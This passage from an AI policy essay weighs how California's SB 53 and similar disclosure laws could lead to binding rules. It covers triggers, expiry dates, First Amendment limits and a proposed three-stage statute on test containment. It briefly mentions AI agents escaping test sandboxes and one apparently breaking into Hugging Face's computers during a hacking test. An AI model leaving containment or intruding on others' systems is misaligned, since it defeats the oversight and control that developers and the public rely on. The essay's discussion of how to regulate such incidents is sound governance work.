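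The comparison with air quality also makes SB 53 look slightly stronger than it is. When the EPA missed a deadline, the old limit on particles stayed in force, but if California's legislature ignores a report under SB 53, there is no limit to fall back on.

An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators than a review date, because the law changes if they do nothing. Companies gain by stalling if a disclosure duty is due to expire, but have a reason to negotiate if the expiring provision is a ban on stricter rules. The 1965 cigarette labelling act included a ban on stricter rules with an expiry date, and soon after that date Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television.

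Frequent reviews also have drawbacks. Officials told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones. Companies may also prefer a mediocre rule that stays the same to a better one that keeps changing, because they have to plan ahead.

#### A trigger

A trigger is a clause that requires an agency to act once someone makes a particular finding. It prevents officials from acknowledging a danger and then doing nothing.

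The Clean Air Act has a trigger of this kind. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the act covered greenhouse gases. This meant that if climate change endangered health or welfare, the EPA had to say so and regulate the gases (Center for Progressive Reform, 2010). The agency made the finding in December 2009 and issued limits for new cars a few months later, although Congress had not passed a climate law. In June 2010 the Senate voted 53 to 47 against a resolution to overturn the finding.

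Because of the trigger, opponents of limits needed a majority to stop them, whereas supporters would otherwise have needed a majority in both chambers to pass them. But a trigger does not guarantee that limits will last. In 2025 the EPA itself proposed to withdraw the finding.

### Room for stronger measures

A disclosure law should also leave other governments free to pass stricter rules. The cigarette labelling acts instead blocked some state restrictions for decades. If states are free to set their own rules, developers may face conflicting requirements. Congress could reduce these conflicts by setting one national reporting format while letting states decide what level of safety to require.

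Emergency powers protect the public while officials work on a rule. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* called for a clearly defined procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause the use of a system that poses a substantial risk to public safety. Officials might use such a power by mistake, or to punish a company they dislike. A short time limit and a prompt court hearing would reduce both risks.

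Emergency powers have the weakest connection to later rules of these features, because each order deals with only one model. They could also make legislators think a general rule is unnecessary. They would help more if officials had to publish their reasons for each order, since legislators could gradually learn from them what a general rule should cover.

### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, described three tests that courts use for compelled disclosure:

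| Test | When it applies | What the government has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what somebody must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 Supreme Court case | Commercial statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unduly burdensome |

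Most disclosure laws survive the *Zauderer* test, and few survive strict scrutiny. The choice of test therefore often decides the case.

#### *X Corp. v. Bonta*

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, made that choice harder to predict in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and how many posts they had flagged in each. A company that had no definition could say so. The trial judge applied the *Zauderer* test and let the law stand.

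The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision. It reasoned that the reports were not commercial speech because they would make companies reveal their opinions on politically contentious subjects. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that this part of the law would probably fail. California did not argue that the law could pass strict scrutiny, and it could have asked for less, for example by requiring companies to disclose whether they moderated a category without defining it. The court left open whether a state could require companies to publish their terms of service and describe how they enforce them.

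This reasoning could put SB 53 at legal risk. In 2024, the court gave little weight to an argument California might make for SB 53, that the law only requires developers to describe their existing policies. The Ninth Circuit has also blocked a law that required online services to report on risks to children and how the services reduced those risks. That requirement looks rather like SB 53's duty to summarise risk assessments.

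Catastrophic AI risk is less politically charged than hate speech, but courts may still strike down laws that require disclosures about it, because experts disagree about the risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold noted that courts have struck down cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical in some foods, because scientists disagreed about the danger.

#### xAI's challenge

The first big test for an AI law concerns AB 2013, California's law on training data, which xAI sued to block when it took effect in January 2026. According to *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), the company argued that the law forced it to speak and, in breach of the Fifth Amendment, to give up trade secrets.

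In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they would help people compare AI models. But he used intermediate scrutiny instead of the *Zauderer* test, which is easier for the government to pass, and he wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning its First Amendment claim later.

xAI appealed. In July the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief told the Ninth Circuit that large companies control most of the information about how AI systems work and that transparency laws can break this monopoly. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI at a hearing on 18 November and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not published a decision by 28 November,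 according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reported that the climate ruling lets California require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court temporarily blocked the duties to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

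#### Asking for facts

Sokhansanj and Arnold advised legislators to ask for facts connected to the product instead of judgements, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed question. A well-designed common format would help, for example by having companies report how many times their agents left the sandbox rather than whether the risk of catastrophe is "moderate", which is closer to an opinion. But a format with contentious categories could create a legal problem, because the court in *X Corp.* objected partly to making companies describe their policies in the state's terms.

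Disclosure laws are usually easier to pass than rules about conduct, but they may be harder to defend under the First Amendment because they require developers to say something. A rule that requires a developer to disconnect its test computers from the internet, for example, doesn't compel speech.

### How SB 53 scores

| Feature | Does SB 53 have it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Common reporting format | Partly | All frameworks cover ten topics, but developers choose their own measures |
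| Independent verification | No | The legislature removed the audits |
| Agency with staff and power to make rules | No | Cal OES collects reports but cannot set safety requirements |
| Fixed review date or expiry | Partly | The Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year, but nobody has to review the duties |
| Trigger | No | No finding obliges anyone to act |
| No pre-emption of stricter law | Mostly | The law overrides some city and county rules but does not bind the state legislature |
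| Emergency powers | No | The Attorney General can seek penalties but has no power under the law to stop a release |

SB 53 does best on pre-emption, where it only had to avoid overriding other rules. The Government Operations Agency's November recommendations would fill two of the law's largest gaps, on verification and standards.

### A statute in three stages

A state could combine these features in a law that it passes in 2027. The dates and numbers below are only a sketch.

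| Stage | Start | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | 1 January 2028 | Developers must take reasonable care and report escapes and safeguard failures in a common format. Auditors chosen by the state check the figures. |
| Write the rule | 1 January 2029, or earlier if the trigger applies | A state agency has six months to issue a rule on how developers contain models during tests. |
| Default | 1 January 2030 at the latest | If neither the agency nor the legislature has made a rule, one written into the statute takes effect. |

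The default would be the sandbox rule that the July 2026 hack suggested, which keeps the computers used for hacking tests off the internet.

The trigger would apply if an AI agent broke into another organisation's computers during a test, or if auditors confirmed ten escapes across the industry in a year. A panel independent of the agency that writes the rules would have 90 days to confirm the facts. If something like the Hugging Face hack happened on 11 July 2028, the panel would have to report by 9 October and the agency would have to issue its rule by 9 April 2029. If the agency missed that deadline, the default would apply the next day.

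The panel could also cancel the default if audited figures showed that it would do more harm than good. The law would let a court halt a dangerous model for up to 60 days, let cities adopt stricter rules, and require a review of any containment rule every three years. It should state that the default still applies if a court strikes down the reporting duties.

The legislature could still repeal any of this, but it would have to vote to do so. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the legislature or the agency would write a rule even if the law had no default. If they don't write one, suppose the default has a 60% chance of surviving repeal and lawsuits. The chance of some binding rule is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%. That is above the 54% that made waiting worthwhile in the earlier example, although this default is narrower than the precise rule used there. Companies would also expect the default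 and fight the whole bill harder.

#### The case against automatic triggers

The best objection to an automatic trigger is that it discourages people from looking for the evidence that would set it off. Before 1990, the EPA had to limit only the hazardous air pollutants that it listed, so it could avoid setting limits by listing very few. Developers that must report their escapes already have a reason to look less hard for them. A trigger would add another, because each confirmed escape would bring the rule closer. This would make the evidence collected in the first stage less reliable.

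Auditors could catch some of this, and a break-in at another company is hard to hide because the victim may notice, as Hugging Face did. The fixed date helps more, because the default takes effect in 2030 anyway, so a developer that hides an escape gains two years at most. The developer also has a reason to keep good records, because the panel can cancel the default only based on audited figures.

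But the fixed date requires legislators in 2027 to write a rule for the technology of 2030, which is the problem disclosure was supposed to solve. They could reasonably take that risk with a sandbox rule, because developers would lose fairly little if it proved unnecessary. A pass mark for biological risk would be a much worse default, because there is no reliable test yet to base it on.
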